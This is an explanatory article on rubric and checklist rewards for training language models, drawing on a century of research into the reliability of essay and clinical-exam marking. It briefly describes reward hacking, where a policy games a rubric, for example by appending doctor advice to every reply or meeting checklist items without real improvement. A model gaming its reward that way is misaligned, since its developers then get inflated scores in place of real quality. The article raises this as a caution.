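# Grading rubrics and checklists as rewards for training language models

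## What rubrics, checklists and rewards are

A rubric is a set of criteria for judging a piece of work, often with weights or with descriptions of what good and poor work looks like. Examiners have marked essays against lists of criteria for about a century. Since 2025 AI researchers have also used rubrics to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A second language model marks the answers of the model being trained against the rubric, and a formula turns the marks into one number, called a rubric reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model being trained so that answers with high rewards become more likely.

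The method is mainly for tasks that have no answer key. A program can check the solution to an equation, but a medical explanation or a research report needs a judgement. An examiner can give an essay a single mark, or mark its ideas, organisation and grammar separately and add up the marks. Educators have compared these two approaches since at least the 1930s, and people who train language models now face a similar choice.

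### One answer marked three ways

Suppose someone asks how to treat a small burn from a hot pan and gets this reply: hold the burn under cool running water for twenty minutes, cover it loosely with cling film, and don't put butter on it. The advice is sound, but it leaves out when to see a doctor. Three markers might score the reply as follows (the marks are illustrative).

| Method | What the marker records | Result |
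| --- | --- | --- |
| Holistic scoring | One mark for the whole reply | 7 out of 10 |
| Analytic scoring | Accuracy 5 of 5, completeness 2 of 5, clarity 5 of 5 | 12 out of 15 |
| Checklist | Advises cool running water: yes. Gives a duration: yes. Warns against butter: yes. Explains when to see a doctor: no | 3 out of 4 |

In holistic scoring, the marker judges the whole response at once instead of calculating the mark from parts. (*Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) reserves the term for schemes in which at least two people score each essay independently. The wider sense is more useful here because a language model often marks alone.) In analytic scoring, the marker scores each criterion separately and computes the total from those scores. A checklist is a rubric whose criteria are all yes-or-no questions. Equal weights, as in the 3 out of 4 above, penalize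 missing advice about doctors no more than a missing duration, so many rubrics weight their criteria unequally.

A marker can also use a list of criteria but give only one mark. This is a rubric-guided overall score, which machine-learning papers often call implicit aggregation. Moskal and Leydens (2000) give a small classroom example in *Scoring Rubric Development*. One girl claims that 3.41, 3.42 and so on up to 3.49 are all the numbers between 3.4 and 3.5, another girl disagrees, and pupils have to pick the girl who is right and explain why. An answer that names the right girl is "proficient" if it makes clear that there are more numbers, and "partially proficient" if it implies that the numbers eventually run out. The marker considers both the choice and the explanation but records a single level.

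Rubrics also differ in how many prompts they cover. A generic rubric, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, works for any prompt (the question or instruction that a user gives to a language model). An instance-specific rubric, such as the burn checklist, covers only one. *RubricBench* (2026) tests how well models write rubrics by comparing their rubrics with instance-specific ones written by human annotators. The annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes/no items per prompt without seeing any response. Some items are requirements that the user implied but never stated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for the elderly.

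The distinction between presence-based and absence-based criteria also matters a good deal in training. A response meets a presence-based criterion, such as "gives a duration", by including something, while an absence-based criterion, such as "does not recommend ice", penalises an error or unwanted content. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues, calls such negative criteria "pitfalls" and recommends them for frequent or high-risk mistakes.

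### Reliability, validity and agreement

Reliability, or consistency, is one of two properties a mark needs to be useful. Moskal and Leydens say a student should get the same score regardless of who marks the work and when. Interrater reliability falls when different markers score the same work differently, and intrarater reliability falls when one marker's scoring is inconsistent, for example because they are tired by the fortieth script or know which pupil wrote it.

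Scores also vary with the task and the day, since the same person writes better on some occasions than on others. Douglas Finlayson examined essays by 197 Edinburgh schoolchildren in 1951 and allowed for both sources of variation. Haswell and Elliot report his estimate that three markers reading one essay per child would reach a reliability of .79, where 1 is perfect, and that a second essay from each child would raise it to .88.

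Validity is how well a score supports the conclusions that people draw from it. If teachers marked the decimal question mostly on spelling and sentence structure, any two of them might agree on every mark, but the marks would still be poor evidence of how well students understand mathematics. Moskal and Leydens therefore treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

Researchers usually report agreement between markers as a statistic rather than a raw percentage. A raw percentage can be misleadingly high when most verdicts are "yes", because even two careless markers will often give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible beyond chance. If two markers each answer "yes" to 70% of items, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3). If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80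 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. For marks on a longer scale, studies often use a correlation, which is 1 when two markers' scores rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. Even when the correlation is 1, one marker may be much harsher than the other.

### How a reward changes a language model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt, and each response gets a reward. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new prompts. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) applies this cycle to a model that searches for sources and writes long reports. The policy writes reports for a query, a language model called the judge scores each report from 0 to 4 on every criterion, and the algorithm uses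 the combined score to update the policy.

That study uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares responses to the same prompt with one another. If four responses to the burn question earn rewards of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, their average is 0.5. GRPO raises the probability of the response at 0.75, lowers the probability of the one at 0.25, and leaves the other two roughly unchanged. If all four had earned the same reward, the policy would have learned nothing from that prompt, however good or bad the responses were. A rubric is therefore useful to GRPO only when it gives different rewards to the policy's responses to the same prompt.

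Many set-ups also penalize the policy for drifting from the model it started as. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual objective as the expected reward minus β × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO is in current commercial use. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used it in training the specialist components of DeepSeek-V4, according to that model's card.

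Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. To build these pairs with a rubric, a judge first scores several responses, then a high-scoring response becomes the chosen one and a low-scoring response the rejected one. Standard DPO uses only which response was chosen, so the size of the gap between their rubric scores has no effect on training.

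Training makes the policy better at whatever earns the reward. Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises while the responses move away from the quality it was meant to measure. For instance, a policy could end every reply with a line about seeing a doctor, even when the question is about tax. A similar problem in education is score inflation, where test scores rise more than learning does, commonly because of teaching to the test. The usual safeguard is to check for generalisation, meaning improvement that also appears on tasks and tests not used in training.

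### Where rewards came from before rubrics

The simplest source of reward is automatic checking, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has concentrated on mathematics and programming because programs can check answers in those fields. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even in those fields, somebody has to decide what else to reward, such as style or the length of the reasoning.

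The standard source of rewards for open-ended tasks has been a reward model. People pick the response they prefer from each pair, and developers train the model on those choices to score new responses. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shan and Shao's main complaint is that the score is just a number, so nobody can tell from it why one response scored higher than another.

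A developer can also skip the preference data and ask a capable language model to judge the whole response. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar method, in which the model gave itself feedback on open-ended questions by taking several votes. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two responses, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 87.0 with a single verdict and 89.6 with the majority of six votes. Most of the improvement came in the harder chat comparisons and in reasoning. Essay examiners had found decades earlier that pooling several judgements gives a steadier result, as discussed below.

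A rubric reward still uses a judge, but the judge scores the response against written criteria. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), a rubric generator model writes criteria for the prompt. A judge then gives each criterion a 1 or a 0 with a short rationale, and the reward is a weighted average of those scores. The judge in *DR Tulu* (2025), another project on research reports, can also give half credit. Rubric rewards can be inexpensive. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on 402 prompts, split between training and validation, with an average of just over seven expert-selected yes/no criteria per prompt. The judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps.

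Rubrics and checklists give the developer a reward that a person can inspect criterion by criterion. But *Autorubric* cautions that such rewards are not verifiable in the way that a program's check is, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* says they depend strongly on the quality of the grader. *DR Tulu* is more optimistic, arguing that concrete items leave less room for a judge's biases and give consistent scores from one run to the next. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim about graders, and educational researchers have long tested similar claims.

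### A short history of marking essays

The oldest way to mark an essay is for one reader to apply a private standard that nobody checks, which Haswell and Elliot call "connoisseurship". By the early twentieth century, analytic scoring was also popular in classrooms and examinations. In 1936 Philip Hartog, Edmond Rhodes and Cyril Burt published a British study in which ten experienced teachers marked seventy-five essays by overall impression. Burt's statistics showed that the teachers' pooled impressions were more reliable than any single teacher's mark. In 1940 the English county of Devon used pooled impressions in its entrance examination for secondary school. Four teachers quickly read each of some 2,500 essays, and the examiners averaged the four scores.

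Readers who grade without a rubric can disagree widely. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), 53 readers graded 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-point scale. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. They gave 94% of the papers at least seven of the nine possible grades, and every paper received at least five different grades. The median correlation between two readers' grades was .31.

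Diederich and colleagues wanted to see how readers' opinions differ when nobody controls the grading, so they picked readers from six fields. We shouldn't expect the same .31 from trained examiners with a common standard. More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader, but the rest showed a core of agreement on general merit, along with five "schools of thought" whose members tended to grade alike. The researchers named the schools after what seemed to drive them: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording.

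Supporters of analytic marking and supporters of a single overall mark could both use this result. Diederich turned the five factors into a marking scale for schoolteachers. It was published in 1966 and became one of the best-known analytic schemes in the United States. Haswell and Elliot put more weight on the core of agreement and read it as statistical support for giving one overall mark.

Large testing programmes adopted holistic scoring partly because they had so many essays to mark. In December 1963 the College Board, which runs admission tests for American colleges, included a 20-minute essay in its English Composition Test, and about 80,000 candidates wrote one. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964) records that 145 readers marked the essays in the following week, and that each candidate's score was the sum of two readings. Each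 reader therefore averaged about 1,100 readings, which left little time to mark six qualities separately.

Three years later, Fred Godshalk, Frances Swineford and William Coffman gave the practice research backing. They collected five essays from each student, had five readers score every essay on a three-point scale, and found that quick overall marks were reliable and added information that objective tests missed. Five readings of five essays provide far more evidence per student than two readings of one. Enthusiasm for holistic scoring may have peaked in the 1980s, by Haswell and Elliot's estimate, but large testing programmes still use it. Analytic scales remained in use among teachers, who have to tell pupils what to work on next.

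### From constitutions to prompt-specific rubrics

Constitutional AI, an early method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, has a model criticise and compare responses using a "constitution", a fixed list of written principles that applies to every prompt. The model's judgements supply training feedback that would otherwise come from people. Two years later, Tong Mu and colleagues at OpenAI published Rule Based Rewards, which turned short natural-language rules about safe behaviour directly into part of the reward. Shan and Shao regard a prompt-specific rubric as the same kind of object as a constitution, but narrowed from what matters in general to what matters for a particular question. They borrow Bayesian terms, calling the constitution a "prior" and the rubric a "posterior", but caution that not all systems that revise their own rubrics during training perform exact Bayesian updating.

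Researchers began using prompt-specific rubrics as rewards in 2025. *Rubrics as Rewards* (July 2025) used GRPO. Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues wrote a checklist for each instruction, trained with DPO, and called their method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) says that both provide finer-grained supervision, but that neither was tried on long research reports, which have no reference answer. *DR Tulu* addressed such reports in November 2025, using rubrics that change during training. In August 2026, Shan and Shao listed more than a dozen methods that use prompt-specific rubrics as rewards, some of them for models that handle images or sound.

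Judging by their technical reports, developers of large commercial models have adopted the idea too. DeepSeek is the clearest case because its practice can be followed over time. In late 2024 it relied on its model's own votes for open-ended questions. A year later, for DeepSeek-V3.2, it kept rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks (those where the model acts through software tools) and used a judge with a separate rubric for each prompt for general tasks. Shan and Shao also list the reports on Kimi K2, Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as describing rubric-like criteria.

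"Rubric-like" is a loose term that could cover anything from a few standing principles to a checklist for every prompt. The developers listed are all Chinese companies that release their models' weights, so the list isn't evidence of what American laboratories do with their closed models. A report that a company trained with rubrics is evidence that the method is practical at scale, but not of how much the rubrics contributed, because the finished model also reflects its data, its size and every other stage of training. Measuring that contribution requires training the same model with and without separate criteria and comparing the results.

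## Choosing between one overall mark and separate criteria

One marker's overall mark can be very unreliable. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott had 142 teachers mark the same two English papers out of 100. The marks ranged from 60 to 97 for one paper and from 50 to 97 for the other, as Jönsson and Balan recount in *Analytic or Holistic* (2018). Teachers often disagree with their own earlier marks too. In a 1930 study, Walter Eells had 61 teachers re-mark history and geography answers after eleven weeks, and only about a quarter gave most of the answers the same mark both times.

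Splitting the judgement into criteria could make marking more reliable. Markers would at least be looking for the same things, and averaging several marks should cancel some of the error in each. Less of the error cancels if a marker's errors on different criteria tend to go in the same direction.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose a marker scores k criteria. Each mark contains an error with variance s² (the average squared size of the error), and r is the correlation between the errors on any two criteria. The variance of the sum of the errors is then ks² + k(k − 1)rs², with one s² for each criterion and one rs² for each ordered pair of different criteria. Averaging divides the sum by k, and therefore the variance by k², which gives:

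error variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

The table gives this as a share of s², the error variance of a single criterion mark.

| Number of criteria | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.51 |

Averaging ten criteria with independent errors removes nine tenths of the error variance of a single criterion. If the errors correlate at 0.5, averaging removes less than half of it, however many criteria are added. The fraction that remains is r + (1 − r)/k, where r is the correlation and k is the number of criteria, and adding criteria shrinks only the second term.

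A common cause of a high r is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects every separate mark. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. A marker who likes the friendly tone of the burn advice may give it one point too many for each of accuracy, completeness and clarity, and averaging the three marks doesn't remove the error. A marker who is harsh about everything also raises r. Harshness matters less when a judge scores responses for GRPO, because a constant deduction cancels out, whereas a halo varies between responses and stays in the reward.

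Having one marker score ten criteria is no substitute for having ten markers. Different people have different tastes, so their errors correlate less than one person's errors across criteria. This is why pooling markers' impressions worked so well for Burt in the 1930s.

Even when r is low, two things can limit the benefit of averaging. The s² in the formula applies to a criterion mark, and markers may find "is the vocabulary good?" harder to answer consistently than "how good is this essay?". If so, averaging has to make up for the extra inconsistency before it improves on a single overall mark. Averaging also can't remove an error that all markers share, such as a preference for confident prose.

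### Fourteen yes/no questions against one scale

Schipolowski and Böhme (2016), in *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education*, compared the two methods on short texts, such as newspaper reports and letters to the editor, by 1,365 German pupils in grade 8. One group of seven raters answered 14 yes/no questions about each text. Five questions covered language (spelling, grammar, punctuation, vocabulary and syntax), four covered structure and five covered content. A second group of seven gave each text an overall mark on a five-level scale. In separate rounds, the second group also marked each text as a whole on four-level scales for content, style and correctness of language, which Schipolowski and Böhme call "semi-holistic".

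The researchers randomly assigned raters to the groups, though two people were in both, and gave each rater about 80 hours of training per scoring system. For each of the seven writing tasks, two raters independently scored about 200 texts under each system. The table gives the median agreement between two raters. Agreement is measured by kappa for the single criteria and by the intraclass correlation, which is comparable, for everything else.

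| Aspect of the text | One yes/no criterion | Sum of the criteria | One scale for the whole text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | .46 | .73 | .69 |
| Content | .46 | .60 | .71 |
| Structure or style | .49 | .63 | .62 |
| Language | .44 | .67 | .66 |

Raters marked a single narrow criterion much less consistently than the whole text. Agreement was lowest on vocabulary, where it was very low on all seven tasks, and the researchers dropped that criterion from their later analyses. Adding up all 14 answers brought reliability to .73, barely above the .69 for one overall mark. Raters were also more consistent with themselves on the broad scales (.84) than on the yes/no criteria (.71).

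Raw percentages would have given the opposite impression, because two raters agree by chance far more often on a yes/no question than on a five-level scale. They gave the same answer to a yes/no question 83% of the time, but exactly the same overall mark only 57% of the time. (In 97% of cases the two overall marks were within one level of each other.)

The formula helps to explain why fourteen answers improved reliability so little. If every criterion had measured the same quality and the errors had been independent, marks with a reliability of .46 would have produced a total with a reliability of about .92. The actual figure was .73, which implies a correlation of roughly .26 between a rater's errors on different criteria, still assuming a single quality. This is an upper estimate because the criteria measured more than one quality, which also lowers the total's reliability.

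The two systems were nearly equal in validity. Schipolowski and Böhme corrected for rater error and then compared how the two systems measured the same quality, such as content. On the four tasks they analysed, the correlations were between .81 and 1, except for one of .63. Both systems separated correct language from the rest of writing ability, and both had trouble separating content from structure or style. This similarity shows that the methods measure much the same thing, but not that they measure good writing.

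Teachers most want separate criteria for giving feedback to individual pupils, which is where the criteria did worst. Many were too unreliable for this, and adding their scores together to make them reliable loses the detail. A rubric reward has a similar weakness. Training uses the total, so unreliable verdicts on single criteria may do limited harm there, but a developer who reads them one by one to find out why a response scored badly has the same problem as the teacher.

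This one study is limited evidence. The texts averaged only 76 to 100 words. The analytic raters also answered all 14 questions about one text before moving to the next, while the other group reshuffled the texts before using each new scale. Schipolowski and Böhme think that answering all the questions together may have encouraged a halo effect. Still, the results for the semi-holistic scales suggest that a few broad criteria can be as reliable as the sum of many narrow ones.

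### Science answers

Science questions seem better suited to separate criteria than essays, since an answer either mentions the relevant idea or doesn't. Stephen Klein and colleagues tested this in *Analytic Versus Holistic Scoring of Science Performance Tasks* (1998). Analytic scoring took longer and made markers more consistent on individual questions, but scores for a whole task were no more reliable than under holistic scoring. A total over several questions already averages out much of the marking error. Much of the remaining uncertainty probably comes from pupils doing better on some tasks than on others, which more careful marking can't reduce.

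Agreement can also be so high under both methods that there is little left to gain. In *Comparison of Machine Learning Performance Using Analytic and Holistic Coding Approaches* (Jescovitch, Scott and colleagues, 2021), people scored written science answers both ways to train automatic scoring systems. Kappa ranged from .75 to .87 for holistic scores and from .78 to .89 for totals built from separate yes/no judgements. Both ranges are far above the German values for single criteria, which fits the idea that the presence of a scientific concept is easier to recognise than good vocabulary.

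Markers may have other reasons to prefer criteria. Waltman, Kahn and Koency (1998), in *Alternative approaches to scoring*, tried two scoring methods on six science tasks for middle-school pupils. Both were fairly holistic, but one directed raters more towards separate features of the answer. The raters overwhelmingly preferred that one for information they could use to improve their teaching. Waltman and colleagues also concluded that the two methods were not equally suitable for decisions about pupils, so the raters' preference does not show which method is better for those decisions.

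### A rubric in untrained hands

Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, found that a rubric made markers disagree more. They wrote two essays on economic globalisation and had more than 300 university students, many of them practising teachers, each mark one. One essay was elegant but didn't properly answer the question and cited no sources. The other answered every part of the question and cited sources, but had 20 deliberate errors in spelling, grammar and structure.

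Everyone marked the essay out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. The rubric gave 25 points each to organisation, synthesis of the argument and understanding of globalisation, 15 to the use of sources and 10 to writing mechanics. With the rubric, the standard deviation of the marks, a measure of how far they spread around their average, rose in all four groups, from between 10 and 13 points to between 14 and 15.

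The marks for individual criteria look like a clear case of the halo effect. The elegant essay cited no sources but averaged 8.65 out of 15 for them, and at least one marker gave it 22, which is above the maximum. It also scored higher than the correct essay on understanding of globalisation, with 18.15 out of 25 against 16.05. Mechanics were worth only a tenth of the total, but markers who disliked the spelling evidently took points off under other criteria.

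We can roughly estimate r from these figures. Everyone in a group marked the same essay, so their marks vary only because the markers disagreed. If the errors on the five criteria had been independent, the standard deviation of the totals for the elegant essay would have been about 10 points. It was 16, which implies an average correlation of about 0.4 between the errors, and the other essay gives almost the same result. At r = 0.4, the average of five marks has 52% of the error variance of a single mark. Part of this correlation must come from some markers being harsher or more lenient than others, but we can't separate that from the halo effect because each marker marked only one essay.

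The experiment is weaker evidence against rubrics in general. Almost none of the markers had trained with this rubric, and all of them used it second, after they had formed an opinion. Rezaei and Lovorn also wrote the essays so that better style came with worse content, which they admit is an extreme case. But the rubric's fifteen points for citing sources, about as concrete as a criterion gets, did not stop markers from rewarding an essay that cited none.

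### Training, experience and smaller decisions

A 2007 review by Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby is kinder to rubrics. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic and specific to the topic and come with example answers or training. Yet most of the assessments they reviewed still fell short of the usual threshold for acceptable reliability, as Jönsson and Balan point out. (Jonsson and Jönsson are the same person.)

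Even experienced teachers can interpret the same rubric differently. In *How Raters Differ*, by Sollerman, six of them used shared rubrics to rate the reasoning, communication and method of 74 Swedish students in oral mathematics tests. They seldom gave exactly the same rating. Some of the differences were systematic, with one teacher consistently rating students higher than another.

Jönsson and Balan's experiment, which is often cited in favour of analytic grading, divided the grading by assignment rather than by criterion. Thirteen Swedish teachers graded four English assignments by each of four 12-year-olds at intervals during a semester, then gave each pupil an overall grade. Eleven others received all 16 texts at once and gave only the overall grades. Pairs of teachers in the first group chose the same overall grade 66% of the time, against 46% in the second, and kappa was .60 against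 .41.

"Analytic" here means a grade for each assignment, not a mark for each criterion. The teachers in the analytic group had also seen every text before the final grading, which may have helped them. Both groups ranked the pupils in almost the same order, with average rank correlations of .97 and .94, so the teachers disagreed mostly about what grade the writing deserved.

Jönsson, Balan and Hartell (2021), in *Analytic or holistic*, repeated the comparison with 74 teachers. Analytic grading again produced more agreement, clearly so in English, but the difference in mathematics was not statistically significant. The analytic group more often justified a final grade by referring to grade levels without naming any criteria, while the holistic group wrote more about the criteria. Greater agreement is welcome when grades decide who gets into a school, but it doesn't show that the teachers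 paid closer attention to the quality of the work.

In a British study, *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026) collected four years of marks for undergraduate essays. Two assessors read each essay and gave it both a holistic and an analytic score, using holistic grade descriptions for 212 essays and analytic ones for 62. The two kinds of score did not differ significantly, but experienced assessors came closer to the final grade than inexperienced ones.

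The title claims slightly more than this design can support. An assessor who has just given an essay 65 overall is unlikely to give it an analytic total of 50, so we would expect the two methods to produce similar scores. Closeness to the final grade is also not the same as agreement between two independent markers. Still, the finding is consistent with Rezaei and Lovorn's failed rubric and with the training that Jonsson and Svingby recommend. In a rubric reward, a capable judge model takes the place of the experienced assessor, and the reliability of such judges is a separate empirical question.

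### Checklists and global ratings in medicine

For decades, medical schools have compared the two methods on the same performances. They usually do so in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move through timed stations. At one station they might take a history from an actor playing a patient, and at the next carry out a procedure. The examiner can complete a checklist of things the candidate should do, give a global rating of overall performance, or do both. A global rating may use one scale or several broad ones.

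*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies that used both methods to assess doctors or trainee doctors in simulations. Half of the studies were about surgery. Pooling the results gave these reliabilities, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Consistency between | Checklist | Global rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
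| Raters watching the same performance | .81 (.75 to .85) | .78 (.71 to .83) |
| Items on the same form | .66 (0 to .84) | .92 (.84 to .95) |
| Stations taken by the same candidate | .69 (.56 to .77) | .80 (.73 to .85) |

Raters agreed about equally well with either form, which gives little support to the common belief that checklists are more objective. The forms differed more in how consistent a candidate's scores were across stations. Global ratings varied less than checklist scores, which is useful if the examination is meant to measure general competence. Some of this gap might arise just because each checklist lists different actions, whereas examiners can use one global scale for many tasks.

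The .92 for items on a global form is harder to interpret. Skilled surgeons will tend to do well on organisation, fluency and use of instruments, but an examiner whose overall impression influenced every item score (a strong halo effect) would produce the same pattern. High consistency between items therefore can't establish whether a global rating is valid, and the same is true of a rubric whose criterion scores rise and fall together.

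The two forms ranked candidates similarly, with a pooled correlation of .76. The true overlap is probably smaller than this suggests, because an examiner who fills in both forms carries errors from one to the other. Without shared errors, measures with reliabilities of .81 and .78 can't be expected to correlate much above .79, so a correlation of .76 would mean that the two forms measured almost the same thing.

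Adding items to a checklist is not an easy way to make it more accurate. In *Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability*, Hurley, Giffin and colleagues (2015) showed 57 emergency doctors the same four scripted videos of a medical student examining patients. Each doctor used 20-item checklists for two of the videos and 40-item checklists for the other two. The longer checklists contained the same 20 core items plus 20 less important ones. A panel of four physicians had decided the correct answers by watching the videos repeatedly.

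The doctors marked 85.6% of the core items correctly with the short lists and 84.5% with the long ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Agreement between doctors did not change significantly either. Accuracy varied more with the doctor and the examination being marked. Individual doctors averaged from 72.5% to 92.2%, and accuracy was above 90% for the knee examination but below 75% with the short list for vertigo. Errors tended to favour the student.

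So twenty extra questions need not overload an attentive examiner. The study can't show whether longer checklists separate strong candidates from weak ones, because only one student appeared in the videos. Hurley and colleagues also cite an older study, by Nu Viet Vu and colleagues, in which the actors playing the patients filled in the checklists. The actors did become less accurate as the lists grew from 5 items to 30.

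A better way to improve the total is to collect more samples of the candidate's work. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) combined 188 reliability estimates from 39 studies. Average reliability was .78 across the items within a station but only .66 across stations. Examinations with more stations, or more examiners at each station, had higher than average reliability. Finlayson's estimate of the benefit of a second essay from each child also supports collecting more samples.

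### Do checklists recognise expertise?

Agreement between examiners is of little use if the scoring form gives weaker candidates higher marks. A standard test of validity in medicine is whether scores rise with training, since practising doctors should outscore students. Glenn Regehr and colleagues compared checklists and global ratings on an OSCE in 1998, and later researchers cite their work as evidence that global ratings do better on this kind of test.

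A year later, *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise*, by Brian Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, compared students, residents and practising family doctors. Examiners used both a checklist and a global rating to score their interviews with actors playing patients. The practising doctors received the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores. A likely reason is that an experienced doctor recognises the problem early and skips questions that a student works through one by one. The checklist gives points for each question asked, so a doctor who skips a question because it's unnecessary loses the same points as someone who doesn't know to ask it.

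This does not necessarily apply to all checklists. Ilgen and colleagues found that checklists distinguished between trainees better than earlier work had suggested, and that checklists and overall ratings usually had similar evidence relating them to other measures. Thirty of their 45 studies were of surgery or endoscopy. An expert has less to skip in a procedure with a fixed sequence of necessary steps than in a diagnostic interview.

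When a language model is asked to convert a file, a checklist can list the steps that every good answer must contain. On a medical question, a short answer that covers only the one thing that matters may score lower than a long survey of possibilities if the criteria check whether particular points are present. Models can also learn to write answers that satisfy the checklist without being better, which makes the problem worse.

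Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agreement and Reliability of Global Rating versus Checklist Scores* that checklists also overlook weak candidates. They studied the final examination of 36 medical students in Rwanda, which had 15 stations. At each station, one examiner completed a checklist and then gave the student a global rating of fail, borderline or pass. Over the whole examination, the two scores correlated at .92. The average was 84.3% on the checklists and 94.3% on the global ratings.

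The ten-point gap is weak evidence about which method is better. Ibrahim and colleagues counted a pass as 100%, a borderline as 60% and a fail as 20%, and 469 of the 540 judgements were passes. A student who barely passed a station and one who excelled both got 100% for it, whereas their checklist scores could still differ. At two stations every student passed, so the global rating did not show who had done better.

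Their stronger argument is that examiners failed six performances on the global rating, while no student scored below the pass mark of 64.4% on any checklist. The claim about the checklists seems inconsistent with the spread of the scores. At the hardest station, checklist scores averaged 73.3% with a standard deviation of 10.7 points, so if they followed a bell curve, about one student in five would have scored below the pass mark. Even if the claim is right, each station had only one examiner, so we don't know whether a second examiner would have failed the same six performances, or whether those students really were unsafe. A checklist and a global rating can correlate at .92 and still disagree about the few cases that matter most, but this study doesn't show which is right in those cases.

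### Can a list of criteria be complete?

In *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), the Australian education researcher D. Royce Sadler argues that such failures are not only due to badly written checklists. An experienced marker can recognise good work without being able to list everything that makes it good. Any written rubric therefore includes only a few of the possible criteria, and some criteria become relevant only when a particular piece of work brings them to mind. For example, few people would list "does not contradict itself" until they read an essay that contradicted itself.

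Criteria also overlap, and their effects depend on one another. A daring structure may improve an essay with a clear argument but badly hurt one without, and no fixed set of weights can capture that. Sadler concludes that a marker will sometimes see work that scores well on every criterion but is mediocre as a whole, and sometimes brilliant work that scores poorly. The marker can then adjust the separate marks until the total looks right, so that the rubric no longer determines the result, or leave a total they believe is wrong.

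*Same grade for different reasons, different grades for the same reason* (2024) draws on interviews with ten examiners of undergraduate theses. It starts from the premise that shared criteria don't lead to consistent assessment of such complex work, because the result depends on how examiners understand the rubric and on their own views of a good thesis. The interviews suggest that two examiners can reach the same total for different reasons, in which case their agreement hides a disagreement about quality.

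None of this makes a single overall mark the better measure. It also reduces a complicated piece of work to one number, and it doesn't record how the marker reached that number. Sadler's brilliant essay with a poor total is evidence against the rubric only if the marker's overall impression is right. The teachers who marked the same paper gave it anything from 50 to 97, so some of them must have been wrong, and Diederich's readers also disagreed widely.

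Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined what critics of rubrics have actually shown. They took 93 passages from 27 publications and sorted the complaints into six themes. With few exceptions, they found, the evidence behind the complaints was neither direct nor strong, and several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Many also had a narrow idea of rubrics and assumed that their only use was in high-stakes tests or other final assessments. Panadero and Jonsson want researchers to test the alleged limitations instead of arguing about them in general. (Jonsson is hardly a neutral judge, having co-written both the 2007 review and the Swedish experiments.)

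This is a fair reply to critics who claim that rubrics do harm in classrooms, but only a partial reply to Sadler, who argues that no list can be complete. One convincing example would establish that, and Hodges and colleagues arguably supply it. But Sadler can't establish by argument how much a reasonable list leaves out. It seems to leave out very little for short texts by German schoolchildren, since the total across criteria and the overall mark measured almost the same thing. For experienced doctors interviewing patients, it left out enough to reverse the ranking. The omissions probably grow with the difficulty of the task and the skill of the person doing it, which is a worry for anyone using rubrics to train models that are already good.

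One practical compromise is to use both kinds of mark. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend a weighted combination, in which the checklist makes sure that candidates cover critical steps and the global rating allows for clinical reasoning. The arithmetic from the start of this section also applies here. If one examiner gives both marks, a halo effect can influence both, so the second mark adds less information than it appears to.

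Part of Panadero and Jonsson's defence of rubrics doesn't apply to training with rewards. They object that critics ignore the use of rubrics for feedback, where a missing criterion does limited damage because a teacher can add a comment and a student can ask a question. In GRPO with a rubric reward, the policy gets only a number, so nothing makes up for an important criterion that the rubric omits.

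## Writing the criteria

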